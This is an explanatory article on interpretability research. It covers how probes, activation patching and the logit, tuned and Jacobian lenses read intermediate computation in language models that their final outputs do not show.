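# Layer-by-layer probing and the computation hidden by a language model's final output

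## What a final answer leaves out of a model's computation

A language model is a program that assigns probabilities to text. Almost all current ones are transformers, neural networks that produce one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time from the tokens before it. Users see only these tokens, and most of the tests that researchers run examine only them. But before producing the first token of an answer, the model carries out a long series of calculations, and anyone with access to its internals can record the intermediate numbers. In layer-by-layer probing, researchers study those numbers to find out whether they contain steps, alternatives or results that the final token doesn't show.

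### From text to the next token

The model first splits its input into tokens, often in ways a reader would not expect. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, splits "Colosseum" into four tokens, according to *PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026), which describes a tool for teaching non-experts how such models work internally. A token's place in the text is its token position. At each position, the model turns the token into a vector, a long list of numbers, which a stack of layers then revises step by step. *Week 1*, a Northeastern University course page, describes the result as a grid with a column for each token and a level for each layer. The vector in each cell is a hidden state.

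Layers revise a vector by adding to it. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of methods for studying model internals, write the hidden states after layer ℓ as follows, leaving out a rescaling step:

h′(ℓ) = h(ℓ−1) + Attn(h(ℓ−1))

h(ℓ) = h′(ℓ) + MLP(h′(ℓ))

The MLP is a small network that processes each position separately. Attn stands for attention, which brings in information from other positions. Researchers call the running vector at each position the residual stream. Each layer adds its result to this stream, so what an early layer wrote can still be there at the end, whether or not any later layer used it.

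Attention is the only way information moves between positions. As Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024) explain in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, each layer has several attention heads working in parallel. A head at position i assigns weights only to positions up to and including i, transforms the vectors at those positions, and adds their weighted sum to the stream at i. In "The capital of Illinois is", the stream at "is" starts with no information about Illinois, so any it later holds must come through attention to earlier positions.

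After the last layer, a matrix called the unembedding converts the hidden state into one score, called a logit, for each token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing each result by their sum. A selection rule then picks one token. It may always take the most probable one (greedy decoding) or draw at random in proportion to the probabilities.

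A language model's computation runs in two orders. Within one pass, it moves up through the layers. Across the text, it moves from token to token, as each chosen token joins the input and the model runs again. Lincroft and colleagues point out that each new run has only the model's fixed weights and the text so far to work from. Together, the two orders limit how written reasoning can use earlier results. Attention at layer 31 reads what layer 30 produced at earlier positions, so a result that first appears in layer 30 can reach later positions only from layer 31 upward. To get back to the bottom layer, it has to pass through a token, which carries far less information than a vector of several thousand numbers.

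### Two runs with the same answer

Suppose that a model with four layers receives the question about the capital of Illinois in two different wordings. (The wordings have to differ, since the same weights and the same text give the same hidden states.) Both times it answers "Springfield" rather than "Chicago". The example comes from Hu, Lepori and Franke (2025), in *Signatures of human-like processing in Transformer forward passes*, who collected capitals with a more populous and so more tempting rival. Their measure is the log-odds of the correct answer,

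log p(Springfield) − log p(Chicago),

which is positive when Springfield has the higher probability. To calculate it before the last layer one needs a readout, meaning any method that turns a hidden state into a quantity people can read. Hu and colleagues used the logit lens, which applies the model's own final output step to an earlier layer. The numbers below are invented; each share is Springfield's part of the probability that the two cities hold between them.

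| Layer | Run A: log-odds | Run A: share | Run B: log-odds | Run B: share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +0.5 | 62% | −1 | 27% |
| 2 | +1 | 73% | −2 | 12% |
| 3 | +2 | 88% | −0.5 | 38% |
| 4 (output) | +3 | 95% | +0.3 | 57% |

The chosen token is the same in both runs, so it can't distinguish them. The final probabilities can, because Springfield leads by about 20 to 1 in run A but by only 1.35 to 1, nearly even, in run B. But they don't show how the lead changed between layers. In run B, Chicago was ahead for the first three of the four layers. A third run could go −1, −2, −0.5, +3 and end with the same probabilities as run A despite a quite different history. A narrow final margin doesn't reveal a reversal either, since a run that rose slowly from +0.1 to +0.3 would also finish like run B.

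Both shapes occur in real models. On the capitals with a tempting rival, Hu and colleagues found that in OLMo-2 13B, a mid-sized open model, the wrong city was more probable in the middle layers and the right one was more probable later. The right city was more probable throughout in the much larger Llama-3.1 405B, and the wrong one throughout in the small GPT-2. These are three illustrative curves from a study of 18 language models. The log-odds also leave something out, because they compare two tokens and ignore the rest of the vocabulary. At layer 2 of run B, both cities might have tiny probabilities while some unrelated word has a much higher one.

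Endpoint evaluation judges a model only by its final output. Barez and colleagues stress that two models with the same outputs on every test input may still compute them differently. This matters in practice because, despite their identical test scores, one model may rely on features that also work on other inputs while the other relies on a shortcut that fails when the inputs change.

### Four meanings of "output"

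Claims that a model's output hides something are ambiguous, because "the output" can mean any of four things: the single token chosen, the probability distribution over every token in the vocabulary, the set of answers obtained by asking the same question repeatedly, or the written text, which may run to thousands of tokens.

Information missing from the chosen token may appear in the distribution or the written text. In run B, the chosen token is Springfield, but the distribution ranks Chicago close behind. If the two cities held all the probability, a user who sampled a hundred answers would get Chicago about 43 times, compared with about 5 in run A. Repeated sampling can therefore estimate the distribution, but slowly, especially for rare tokens. A token with a probability of 1 in 1,000 takes about 3,000 samples to have a 95% chance of appearing at least once. Under greedy decoding, repeated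 sampling adds nothing because every sample is the same. Written text can also include the rival answer. A model that writes "Chicago is the largest city, but the capital is Springfield" mentions Chicago, which a one-word reply would have omitted.

*What do your logits know?* by Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues (2026) at Apple examines how much information the full distribution can reveal. The researchers showed pictures to three models that accept both images and text, and asked questions such as "is there a blue sphere in the image?", to be answered in one word. The answer carries a single bit. Small classifiers could recover nearly everything about the scene from the hidden states at close to the maximum accuracy, including the colours and number of objects that the question never mentioned, though the target's exact position was harder to recover. The logits for "yes" and "no" alone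 retained mainly information relevant to the answer, such as how much noise the researchers had added to the picture. But as the classifiers received more of the highest logits, they could also recover details the question hadn't asked for, including the sphere's material and size and, to some degree, facts about other objects.

This finding is evidence against a simple contrast between information-rich internal states and an information-poor output. Fedzechkina and colleagues note that many commercial interfaces expose the top 20 logits, and repeated sampling can approximate these logits where an interface doesn't expose them. Some of the information a study presents as hidden may therefore be visible to a reader who looks beyond a single token. A fair test of what internal states add should compare them with the output distribution, but many comparisons use only the chosen answer.

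### Probes and patches

The classifiers in the Apple experiment are trained probes. To build one, a researcher runs the model on many inputs with a known property, stores the hidden state from a chosen layer and position each time, and fits a small model that predicts the property from the state. The probe is usually linear, which means it computes Wh + b, where h is the state, W is a matrix of learned weights and b is a constant, and converts the result into a prediction. The researcher then tests the probe on inputs that weren't used to fit it. High accuracy means that the information is present in a form the probe can extract, though there are limits to what this proves about the model.

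A probe can recover the correct answer from a model's hidden state when the model itself answers wrongly. *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026) reports a test on trials in which the model had picked the wrong candidate from about fifty. A probe on the final layer identified the right candidate with an accuracy of 0.739, about 37 times the rate of guessing. *Learning to Read Out* (2026) explains geometrically how the output step can miss an answer that is present in the last hidden state. When the model decides between two tokens, the difference between their logits depends on the hidden state along only one direction, which is fixed by the two tokens' rows in the unembedding matrix. A probe learns its own direction from labelled examples. If the hidden state had just two numbers, and the output step read only the first while the second recorded the correct answer, a probe could find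 an answer that the output never expressed. In Pythia-6.9B, an open model with published training snapshots, probes could detect whether a subject was singular or plural at a stage of training when the model's output step did not yet express the difference.

Activation patching changes a hidden state, whereas a probe only reads it. In an example from Lincroft and colleagues, the model first runs on a source prompt about the location of the Eiffel Tower, which leads to "Paris", and then on a target prompt about the Colosseum, which leads to "Rome". A third pass repeats the Colosseum prompt but replaces the hidden state at one layer and position with the corresponding state from the Eiffel Tower run. If the model now answers "Paris", that state was sufficient to carry over the difference between the prompts. If it still answers "Rome", the difference lay elsewhere. Researchers usually measure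 the change in a score rather than whether the answer changes. For example, if inserting run B's layer-2 state into run A lowered the final log-odds from +3 to +0.4, the effect of the patch would be 2.6.

### Readable, computed, used

Studies of hidden states make three kinds of claim, and each needs different evidence. A property is *readable* if some readout recovers it from a hidden state, and its decodability is how well the readout does so. It is *computed* if the model's own layers worked it out. It is *used* if the later calculation depends on it, so that changing the property inside the model changes the output.

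At layer 2 of run B, the logit lens ranks Chicago above Springfield, so Chicago is readable there. If the prompt mentioned Chicago, the layers might only have copied the name. Otherwise, some part of the model must have supplied it, which is better evidence of computation. A trained probe might also have computed the property itself from simpler information in the state. Only an intervention can show whether Chicago affected the answer. Failing to read something does not show that it had no effect, since Lincroft and colleagues warn that information later layers rely on may never appear as a top-ranked token.

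Probes can read information from a model's internals that the model barely uses, if at all. In *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026) trained transformers with two layers and one attention head per layer on strings of nested brackets such as ([{}]). To close a bracket correctly, the model has to find the most recent one still open. Probes could read three quantities: the depth of nesting, the distance between brackets in the nested structure, and the position of that last open bracket. Removing the directions in the residual stream from which probes had read depth did not lower accuracy on the harder versions of the task. Removing the main directions for distance made almost no difference, although removing the same number of random directions lowered accuracy substantially. Blocking the attention link from the closing bracket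 to its open partner lowered accuracy on widely separated pairs by about 97 percentage points, compared with 1.4 for a random link.

When Sharma and colleagues intervened on the inputs to the attention calculation, they found that the same depth and distance directions did help determine where attention went. It would therefore be too strong to say that the model does not use them. Barez and colleagues also caution that unchanged behaviour after a removal does not establish that the removed information was unused, because a model may hold the same information in more than one place. The task only requires retrieving a single earlier token, which suits one sharp attention link. The experiment leaves open how often readable information has so little effect in larger models working on problems that combine several quantities.

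## What a probe can show in principle

Picking one of four options conveys at most two bits, since log₂ 4 = 2. A hidden state of 4,096 numbers at 16 bits each can store up to 65,536 bits, but with fixed weights the prompt determines the state, and a prompt of 20 tokens from a vocabulary of 128,000 can carry at most about 340 bits. That is still far more than two, so a model that answers a multiple-choice question almost inevitably holds information that its answer omits. It is therefore unsurprising that a probe can find some of this information, but harder to establish whether the model computed it and whether the answer depends on it.

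### Why later layers add no information

Information theory measures uncertainty about a quantity Y by its entropy H(Y), in bits. The mutual information between X and Y is the amount by which knowing X reduces that uncertainty:

I(X; Y) = H(Y) − H(Y | X)

The data-processing inequality limits what calculation can do to this amount. For any function t,

I(t(X); Y) ≤ I(X; Y)

Once a language model's weights are fixed, the states of all positions at layer 10 determine the states of all positions at every later layer, so layer 30 as a whole can't hold more information about the input than layer 10 did. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues, 2020) extends this argument for BERT, a 2018 model that reads a sentence in both directions. If no two sentences produce the same states, one could in principle recover a sentence from its states, so the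 states hold exactly as much information about its grammar as the sentence itself. On this reasoning, a perfect probe would measure a property of English rather than of BERT.

Mutual information assumes an observer who already knows which answers go with which questions. For that observer, a prompt asking for the capital of Illinois determines the answer, even though it doesn't mention Springfield. So by this measure, the model adds no information when it gets from the question to the answer.

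The inequality covers all positions taken together, so attention can still add information to a single position. For example, a prompt might have two tokens, a and b, each a random bit, and the property of interest might be their exclusive-or (XOR), which is 1 when the bits differ and 0 when they match. Attention could copy a to the second position, and the MLP could then compute the XOR and add it to the residual stream.

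| | Before attention | After attention | After the MLP |
|---|---|---|---|
| State at the second position | b | a, b | a, b, a XOR b |
| Information about the XOR, both positions together | 1 bit | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| Information about the XOR, second position alone | 0 bits | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| Information a linear probe can use there | 0 bits | 0 bits | 1 bit |
| Best accuracy of a linear probe there | 50% | 75% | 100% |

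Attention raises the information at the second position without changing the total. The MLP adds no information anywhere, but it raises the linear probe's accuracy from 75% to 100%. Before the MLP, a linear probe can classify three of the four input pairs correctly by separating one pair from the rest. If it has to output probabilities, it does best by always giving 50%, which explains the zero. So when a property becomes more decodable from one layer to the next, it is usually because existing information has moved or become easier to read. In this example, a real computation made the information easier to read, but the rising curve alone would not establish that.

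### Information that a given reader can use

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, built the reader's limits into the definition. Let V be a family of permitted predictors, for example all linear probes. The uncertainty that remains after seeing X is the lowest average surprise that any member f of the family can achieve:

H_V(Y | X) = min over f in V of the average of −log₂ f[x](y)

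Usable information is the improvement over predicting without X:

I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | X)

If V, the family of functions available to the predictor, contains every possible function, usable information reduces to ordinary mutual information. With a narrower family, computation can create usable information, violating the data-processing inequality. Xu and colleagues give the example of an encrypted message, which holds the same Shannon information as the plain text but is almost useless to a reader who can't break the code until it is decrypted. A neural network may likewise make the information in its input more usable. How much is usable depends on the observer, and *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) calls the quantity "observer-relative". The same framework also gives each example a score, which is negative when the predictor would have done better to ignore the input.

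Research on text embeddings illustrates the difference between having information and making it accessible. In *Layer by Layer*, Skean, Arefin and colleagues (2025) used the hidden states of every layer in several language models as input for 32 tasks, such as classifying and clustering texts. In nearly every task some intermediate layer did better than the last, by 2% to 16% on average, and the best layer was often near the middle. The middle layers, which the paper calls "richer", can't contain more information in Shannon's sense than the layers below them, so their advantage over early layers must lie in how accessible the information is, or in how attention has distributed it. The decline towards the end is harder to interpret, because the last layers may have discarded information or only made it harder to extract.

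Skean and colleagues attribute the middle-layer advantage to training on next-token prediction. Four image models trained in other ways improved steadily up to their last layer, while one trained to predict the next patch of an image peaked in the middle. But they report the same advantage for BERT, which isn't trained to predict the next token, so next-token prediction can't be the whole explanation.

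*On the Geometric Structure of Layer Updates in Deep Language Models* (Yoo, 2026) examines how much of a layer's work is re-encoding. For small models of up to 1.4 billion parameters, Yoo fitted simple local maps that predict each position's next state from its current state alone. These maps reproduced the direction of the layer's update almost perfectly. Where they fitted badly, replacing the real state with their prediction changed the model's output more. The rank correlation between the map's error and the change in output was 0.80 to 0.91 in the four Pythia models but only 0.32 in DistilGPT2. Yoo concludes that most updates re-encode what is already there and that the important computation is in the part the maps miss. However, the correlation is partly to be expected, because larger errors usually do more damage. A map that treats each position separately can also compute, as the MLP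 in the XOR example does.

### When the probe does the work

A probe with two hidden units can calculate the XOR of a and b as

ReLU(a + b) − 2 · ReLU(a + b − 1),

where ReLU turns negative numbers into zero. Trained on the state after attention, it would reach 100% before the model had computed anything. Zhou, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Do We Really Need GNNs with Explicit Structural Modeling?*, show the effect on real models. They inserted an extra MLP between a frozen language model and the probe, and scores on grammatical and semantic tasks rose consistently. The paper describes this as enhancing the model's representations, but the model had not changed, so the readout must account for the gain.

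Many researchers therefore prefer linear probes. Pimentel and colleagues argue for the opposite policy. Any probe q gives a lower bound on the mutual information between a property T and a state R,

I(T; R) ≥ H(T) − H_q(T | R),

where H_q is the probe's average surprise, so the best-performing probe gives the closest estimate, however complex it is. This is correct for total information. But total information is the quantity that the data-processing inequality largely settles in advance, and someone looking for an intermediate step wants to know whether the model has made it explicit. Pimentel and colleagues themselves recommend that future work concentrate on ease of extraction.

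Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to tell how much a probe can achieve by itself. Their real task was to label each word in a sentence with one of 45 parts of speech, using states from ELMo, an early language model built on a recurrent network. For the control task they gave every word in the vocabulary a random label, the same wherever the word occurred. Only a probe that memorises the list can do this well. Selectivity is the difference:

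selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

A linear probe on ELMo's first layer scored 97.2% on part-of-speech tagging and 71.2% on a control task with random labels, a difference, or selectivity, of 26.0. An MLP probe was about as accurate on parts of speech (97.3%) but scored 92.8% on the control task, so its selectivity was only 4.5. Ranking layers by selectivity can also give a different order from ranking them by accuracy. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0).

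A two-unit probe is too small to memorise thousands of random labels, so it would look highly selective even while computing the XOR itself. Barez and colleagues therefore go too far when they take high selectivity to mean that the state genuinely encodes the property. Low selectivity can mislead too. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), a probe that works through prompts scored 74.48% on random word labels and so appeared to be the least selective of those compared, although the paper's other tests had suggested the opposite. The control assumes that the state doesn't help with the random task, but a state that clearly records which word it belongs to makes the random labels easier to learn.

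Description length replaces accuracy with a cost. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, imagine a sender who has the states and their labels and a receiver who has only the states, and count the bits needed to transmit the labels. A label that the probe predicts with probability 0.5 costs one bit, and one it predicts with probability 0.99 costs about 0.014. The receiver also needs the probe, and there are two ways to charge for it. The variational code adds the price of its weights:

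L = KL(β ‖ α) − average over β of Σ log₂ p(label | state)

Here α is a distribution over weights agreed in advance, β is the distribution after training, and KL measures how far training moved one from the other. The online code sends the labels in blocks and retrains the probe after each:

L = t₁ log₂ K − Σ log₂ pᵢ(labels in block i + 1 | states)

The first t₁ labels, each with K possible values, take log₂ K bits each to send, and pᵢ is the probe trained on everything sent up to block i. A probe that needs many examples before it predicts well produces a long code. On ELMo's lowest layer, an MLP probe was more accurate on random word labels than on parts of speech (96.3% against 93.7%), but the variational code was far longer for the random labels (267,000 bits against 163,000).

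Other controls change the data or the model. *Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?* (2021), which probed for geographical facts, shuffled the labels across all examples, retrained the probe ten times and averaged the errors. For numerical properties it reports

error reduction = 1 − (error on real labels ÷ error on shuffled labels),

which is 1 for a perfect probe and 0 for one that does no better than with shuffled labels. Shuffling everything can be too weak a test where the label varies with position. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes to predict whether patching in a state from a written chain of reasoning would succeed, which it did more often for states from early in the chain. A probe could therefore score well by recognising position alone. To rule this out, the researchers shuffled labels only among states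 at the same position. All 50 probes at the layers they focused on still beat this control.

Probing a model with random weights shows how much a probe can extract from arbitrary processing. When Voita and Titov replaced ELMo's weights above the word-embedding layer with random ones, part-of-speech accuracy on the first layer fell from 97.8% to 95.7%, still above the 91.3% achieved with the embeddings alone. Random layers can improve a probe's score without having learned anything about grammar, presumably because they mix in information from neighbouring words.

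Text-only baselines ask whether the model is needed at all. Pimentel and colleagues compared BERT with fastText, which gives each word one fixed vector regardless of its sentence. They define the gain over a simplified version c(R) of the state as

G = I(T; R) − I(T; c(R)).

For parts of speech, BERT's estimated gain was positive in only five of eleven languages, and in English it was 0.16 bits out of a total uncertainty of 3.61 bits. The estimate for Turkish was −0.13 bits, but true gain can't be negative, so the probe missed information that was there. A baseline for written reasoning also has to account for the words the model is about to write.

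### Decodable but unused

None of these controls tests whether the model uses the information the probe finds. Belinkov (2021) points out in *Probing Classifiers* that once researchers have extracted the model's states, the rest of the experiment does not involve the model's own task. He describes an experiment in which Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2021) trained models on data where a property had the same value in every example, so it could not help with the task. Probes could still learn to predict the property from the models' states.

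Amnesic probing tests whether a model uses a property by erasing that property from the model's internal states. In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) trained a linear probe on BERT's final states and removed the directions it relied on. They repeated this with a new probe on what was left until no linear probe did noticeably better than always guessing the most common label. They then passed the altered states to BERT's word-prediction step. As a control, they removed the same number of random directions.

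Probes predicted whether a word began a phrase with 85.1% accuracy, against 59.3% for always guessing the most common label. Yet erasing this property barely changed word prediction accuracy, which went from 94.0% to 94.2%. Probes decoded fine-grained parts of speech only slightly more accurately, at 89.5%, but erasing them cut word prediction accuracy from 94.1% to 12.3%, while random removal cut it to 56.5%. Across six properties, probe accuracy had almost no correlation with the drop in word prediction accuracy, though six is a small sample.

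In this experiment, BERT could see the word it was predicting. When Elazar and colleagues hid the word, erasing information about where phrases begin lowered accuracy by 0.8 points, and erasing information about where they end lowered it by 1.5. Both drops were somewhat larger than those from random removal, so phrase boundaries may play a small part after all. They also suggest that BERT may have used the boundaries in earlier layers. For grammatical relations between words, the method had to remove 738 of BERT's 768 dimensions, and random removal was almost as damaging. With the word hidden, both kinds of removal left accuracy at 4.67%, so this comparison doesn't show whether BERT uses grammatical relations in particular. Swapping in a state from another run avoids removing so much information.

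How easily a probe can extract a property may still be some guide to whether the model uses it. Belinkov cites Lovering and colleagues (2021), who found that a model's predictions tended to agree more with properties that were easier to extract, as measured by description length. This is also a correlation, but it suggests that description length may be a better guide to use than accuracy is.

### What a failed probe leaves open

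A probe can have low accuracy on a property that the model does represent. The probe may have been trained on too few examples, or the information may lie at another position or be spread over many. The information may also be in a form that the probe can't extract. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) notes that a highly non-linear encoding can combine high total information with low usable information. Belinkov documents that early probing papers often took low accuracy to mean that the model did not represent the property.

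Elazar and colleagues write that if a probe does no better than chance, the model can't use the information either. This holds only if the rest of the model is no more capable than the probe. In the XOR example, a linear probe that outputs probabilities does no better than chance on the state after attention, but the MLP then computes the XOR from that same state.

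## Reading each layer through the model's own vocabulary

A trained probe can only find a property the researcher chose in advance, and it may compute that property itself. Researchers can partly avoid both problems by feeding a hidden state to the model's own output step. This step turns any vector of the right length into a ranked list of tokens, so it needs no labelled examples and may bring up a word nobody was looking for. These readouts are called lenses, and the three main ones differ in what they do to the hidden state before the output step.

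### The logit lens

Because each layer adds its result to the residual stream, the last hidden state at a position is the state at layer ℓ plus whatever the later layers add:

h(final) = h(ℓ) + F(ℓ+1) + … + F(L)

The logit lens, which the blogger nostalgebraist introduced in 2020, leaves out the later additions:

logit lens = softmax(W_U · norm(h(ℓ)))

Here W_U is the unembedding matrix and norm is the model's final rescaling step. The result is the prediction the model would make if the layers after ℓ added nothing. In GPT-2, nostalgebraist found that these predictions moved fairly steadily towards the final answer.

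The lens worked less well on other models. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues, 2023) reports that in the open models BLOOM and OPT 125M, the lens's top token was often just the input token in more than half the layers. The paper gives two reasons why the lens can fail. The later layers may add something that is far from zero on average, so leaving it out gives the output step a kind of vector it doesn't normally receive. Models also represent the same feature differently at different depths, and the output step fits only the last layer's format.

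The logit lens also favours certain words. Belrose and colleagues averaged its probabilities for each token over many positions, did the same for the model's final output, and measured the gap between the two averages:

D(p ‖ q) = Σ p(v) · log₂(p(v) / q(v)),

where p(v) is token v's average probability in the final output and q(v) its average probability in the lens. In GPT-Neo-2.7B the gap was 4 to 5 bits at most layers. For comparison, the final outputs of a small and a large Pythia model differed by 0.0068 bits. A gap of 4 bits means that the lens typically gives the words the model really predicts about a sixteenth of their proper probability, and gives the excess to others. A word at the top of the list in a middle layer may therefore be one that the lens favours on every prompt. Checking its rank on unrelated prompts would show whether it is.

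### The tuned lens

Belrose and colleagues corrected these faults by fitting a matrix A and a vector b for each layer:

tuned lens = softmax(W_U · norm(A(ℓ) · h(ℓ) + b(ℓ)))

Training leaves the model alone and adjusts only A and b, so as to minimise the average of

D(final output ‖ tuned lens)

over ordinary text. A starts as the identity matrix, which changes nothing, so training begins close to the logit lens. It then runs for 250 steps of about 262,000 tokens each. The tuned lens was much less biased than the logit lens and predicted text better in all the model families tested. A lens trained on LLaMA 13B also worked about as well on the chat model Vicuna, which is derived from it, as one trained on Vicuna itself.

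The lens is trained to match the model's own output, so training doesn't reward it for learning facts that the model never expresses. But this target can also hide intermediate steps. Suppose the prompt asks for the number of legs on the animal that spins webs, and at some layer the state represents "spider" but not yet "eight". If such states usually lead to "eight", the lens can lower its training loss by translating them as "eight".

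Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, found that the tuned lens tended to "skip ahead" to the output on prompts with unspoken intermediate steps. They considered it less useful than the plain logit lens for revealing those steps. They were promoting a rival method, but the finding fits the tuned lens's training objective, which is to match the model's final output. The tuned lens's good scores don't contradict the finding, because a lens that skips ahead will match that output well.

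### The Jacobian lens

Gurnee and colleagues, at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, built their lens on a different quantity: how much the model's outputs would change if the hidden state changed slightly. For a state at layer ℓ and position t, and a final state at the same or a later position t′, the Jacobian matrix

∂h(final, t′) / ∂h(ℓ, t)

lists the effect of each number in the earlier state on each number in the final one. The researchers calculated these matrices for a thousand prompts resembling training text and averaged them over prompts and over both positions:

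J(ℓ) = average of ∂h(final, t′) / ∂h(ℓ, t), for all t′ ≥ t

This gives one matrix per layer, which they then apply to any state:

J-lens = softmax(W_U · norm(J(ℓ) · h(ℓ)))

If J(ℓ) is the identity matrix, the formula reduces to the logit lens. The Jacobian is averaged over prompts because the Jacobian for one prompt mixes a general tendency to say a word with effects specific to how that prompt uses the concept. The average should keep only the general tendency.

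| Lens | Applied to h(ℓ) before the output step | How researchers obtain it | What it is built to recover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logit lens | nothing | no fitting | the prediction if later layers added nothing |
| Tuned lens | A(ℓ) · h(ℓ) + b(ℓ) | training to match the final output at the same position | the best guess at what the model will output |
| J-lens | J(ℓ) · h(ℓ) | averaging effects on present and later final states | words the state tends to make likelier, now or later |

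The matrix J(ℓ) and a fitted matrix A(ℓ) give different results, even though both can be described as straight-line approximations of the remaining layers. *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*, which an outside researcher wrote at Anthropic's request, offers an explanation. A fitted line captures everything that tends to go with a concept, including whatever later layers will compute from it. A derivative captures only the effect of a change too small to set off that further computation.

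An invented example makes the difference concrete. Let s be 1 if "spider" is present in the state and 0 if it isn't. Suppose the later layers pass s on unchanged as the score for "spider", and calculate the score for "eight" as

1 / (1 + e^(−20(s − 0.5))),

which is almost 0 when s = 0 and almost 1 when s = 1. A line fitted to these points has a slope of about 1 for both words, so a readout based on it would list "eight" alongside "spider". The derivative for "spider" is also 1, but for "eight" it is only about 0.0009 at either value of s, because the curve is flat at both ends. A readout based on derivatives would list "spider" almost alone.

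The example works because s takes only two values. Yan, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts*, use a theorem from statistics, Stein's lemma, to show that for a function f of a state h with a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution,

average Jacobian of f = Cov(f(h), h) · Cov(h)⁻¹.

The right-hand side is the slope of the best-fitting line. If hidden states were Gaussian, the J-lens would be a regression, and the reviewer's explanation would fail. Ostrow, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens*, reply that hidden states are notoriously non-Gaussian, with a few values orders of magnitude larger than the rest. Yan and colleagues do allow for this and derive the resulting error, which in Qwen3-8B was larger for layers further from the output. Their proof also treats future outputs as a function of only the state being read, although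 attention makes those outputs depend on other positions too. So the two methods probably differ, but nobody has shown that this difference explains why the tuned lens skips ahead.

### Three sums in order

Gurnee and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.5 the prompt "calc: ( 4 + 17 ) * 2 + 7 =", which it correctly completed with 49. The natural route is to compute 4 + 17 = 21, then 21 × 2 = 42, then 42 + 7 = 49. Neither 21 nor 42 appears in the prompt or the answer. The researchers used the J-lens at the last position to track the rank of each number through the model's layers, which they number by depth from 0 at the bottom to 100 at the top.

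| Depth | J-lens readout at the last position |
|---|---|
| first third | none of the three numbers ranks highly |
| next layers | all three climb together |
| around 71 | 21 is the first to reach the top |
| about 8 later | 42 reaches the top |
| final layers | 49 reaches the top |

The presence of these numbers alone would be weak evidence. All three, including 49, rise together at first, so the lens may partly be registering that some number of about this size is coming. The order is stronger evidence, because each result reaches the top only after the one it depends on. This suggests the model computed 21 and 42 on the way to its answer. However, the timing is less precise than it looks, because the researchers sampled 25 layers, about four points apart on their scale, and 21 and 42 are only about two samples apart.

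Two further checks support the result. Gurnee and colleagues separately carried out activation patching, which affected the calculation at the same depths. The reviewer also points to a test that picked out the same bands of layers using number directions derived from average differences between hidden states, without the J-lens. But the reviewer and two colleagues failed to reproduce the arithmetic result on an open model, Qwen 3.6 27B. They suggest that they may have made a mistake or that the model may be too weak at arithmetic.

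### Noise at the bottom, the next token at the top

In roughly the first third of Claude Sonnet 4.5, the J-lens returns mostly noise. Gurnee and colleagues measured how sharply its scores peak on a few tokens, how often its top tokens include the model's actual next token, and how long the same token stays on top from one position to the next. All three measures were near their lowest values in the early layers and rose at a depth of about 38. From there to about 92, the lens tended to list concepts that persisted across several positions. In the last few layers, that persistence dropped and the lens's top tokens included the next token much more often.

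In one of their examples, they told the model to work out 3² − 2 in its head while copying the sentence "The old painting hung crookedly on the wall". At the fragment "ook" in "crookedly", the J-lens first listed "arithmetic" and "math", then "nine", then "seven". In the final layers it switched to "edly", the fragment the model wrote next. The researchers report that none of the arithmetic was visible in the output distribution, which is a stricter test than checking only the chosen token. Across many similar trials, the target concept appeared in the lens in a substantial share of those where the model was told to think about it, and almost never when there was no instruction.

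Gurnee and colleagues leave open two explanations for the early noise. The early layers may not yet hold anything the model could put into words, or they may hold it in a form that the J-lens can't read. To test whether the model itself changes at a depth of 38, they fed it blends of two country names in varying proportions and tracked its internal state without the J-lens. In the early layers, the state followed the proportions smoothly. From about 38 onwards, it stayed close to one country or the other and switched abruptly between them as the proportions changed. That depth therefore marks a real change in the model, but the test doesn't show that the earlier layers contain no intermediate results. Yan and colleagues found that the lens's approximation errors are largest in those earlier layers, which is a reason to expect that some of the noise comes from the method.

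The last layers can also make a correct answer disappear. In *Do Transformers Use Their Depth Adaptively?*, Curth, Lawrence and colleagues (2026) used the logit lens on puzzles about family relationships. On the longest puzzles, Phi-4-Reasoning, an open model from Microsoft, reached up to 50% accuracy at intermediate layers but only 10% at the output, where its top token was often a blank line to be filled in. They think the model's training on particular answer formats was partly to blame. Evaluating only the final output would have counted these cases as failures of reasoning.

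### False examples and English in the middle

*Overthinking the Truth* (Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt, 2023) had already reported a similar late decline. Halawi and colleagues used the logit lens to follow a model's answers layer by layer after prompts containing incorrect worked examples, such as film reviews with the labels "positive" and "negative" swapped. Accuracy peaked in the intermediate layers and then fell. Ostrow and colleagues describe this result in terms of a critical layer, after which the false examples take effect.

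Belrose and colleagues later extended this work to more models. The work suggests that a model can favour the right answer partway through and still output the wrong one, so the intermediate layers are worth reading. But accuracy in Phi-4-Reasoning also fell in the later layers, even without false examples in the prompt, so a late fall isn't enough to show that a model has been misled. The model may just be about to write something other than the answer.

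In another early finding, Wendler and colleagues (2024) reported that multilingual models pass through an English-like stage in their middle layers before producing words in the target language. Gurnee and colleagues saw something similar with the J-lens. When they asked Claude in Chinese for the opposite of 小 ("small"), it answered 大 ("big"), but the readout from its intermediate layers also included the English words "big", "bigger" and "Chinese". Swapping the directions for "big" and "bigger" with those for "long" and "longer" changed the answer to 长 ("long"), which is better evidence than the readout alone.

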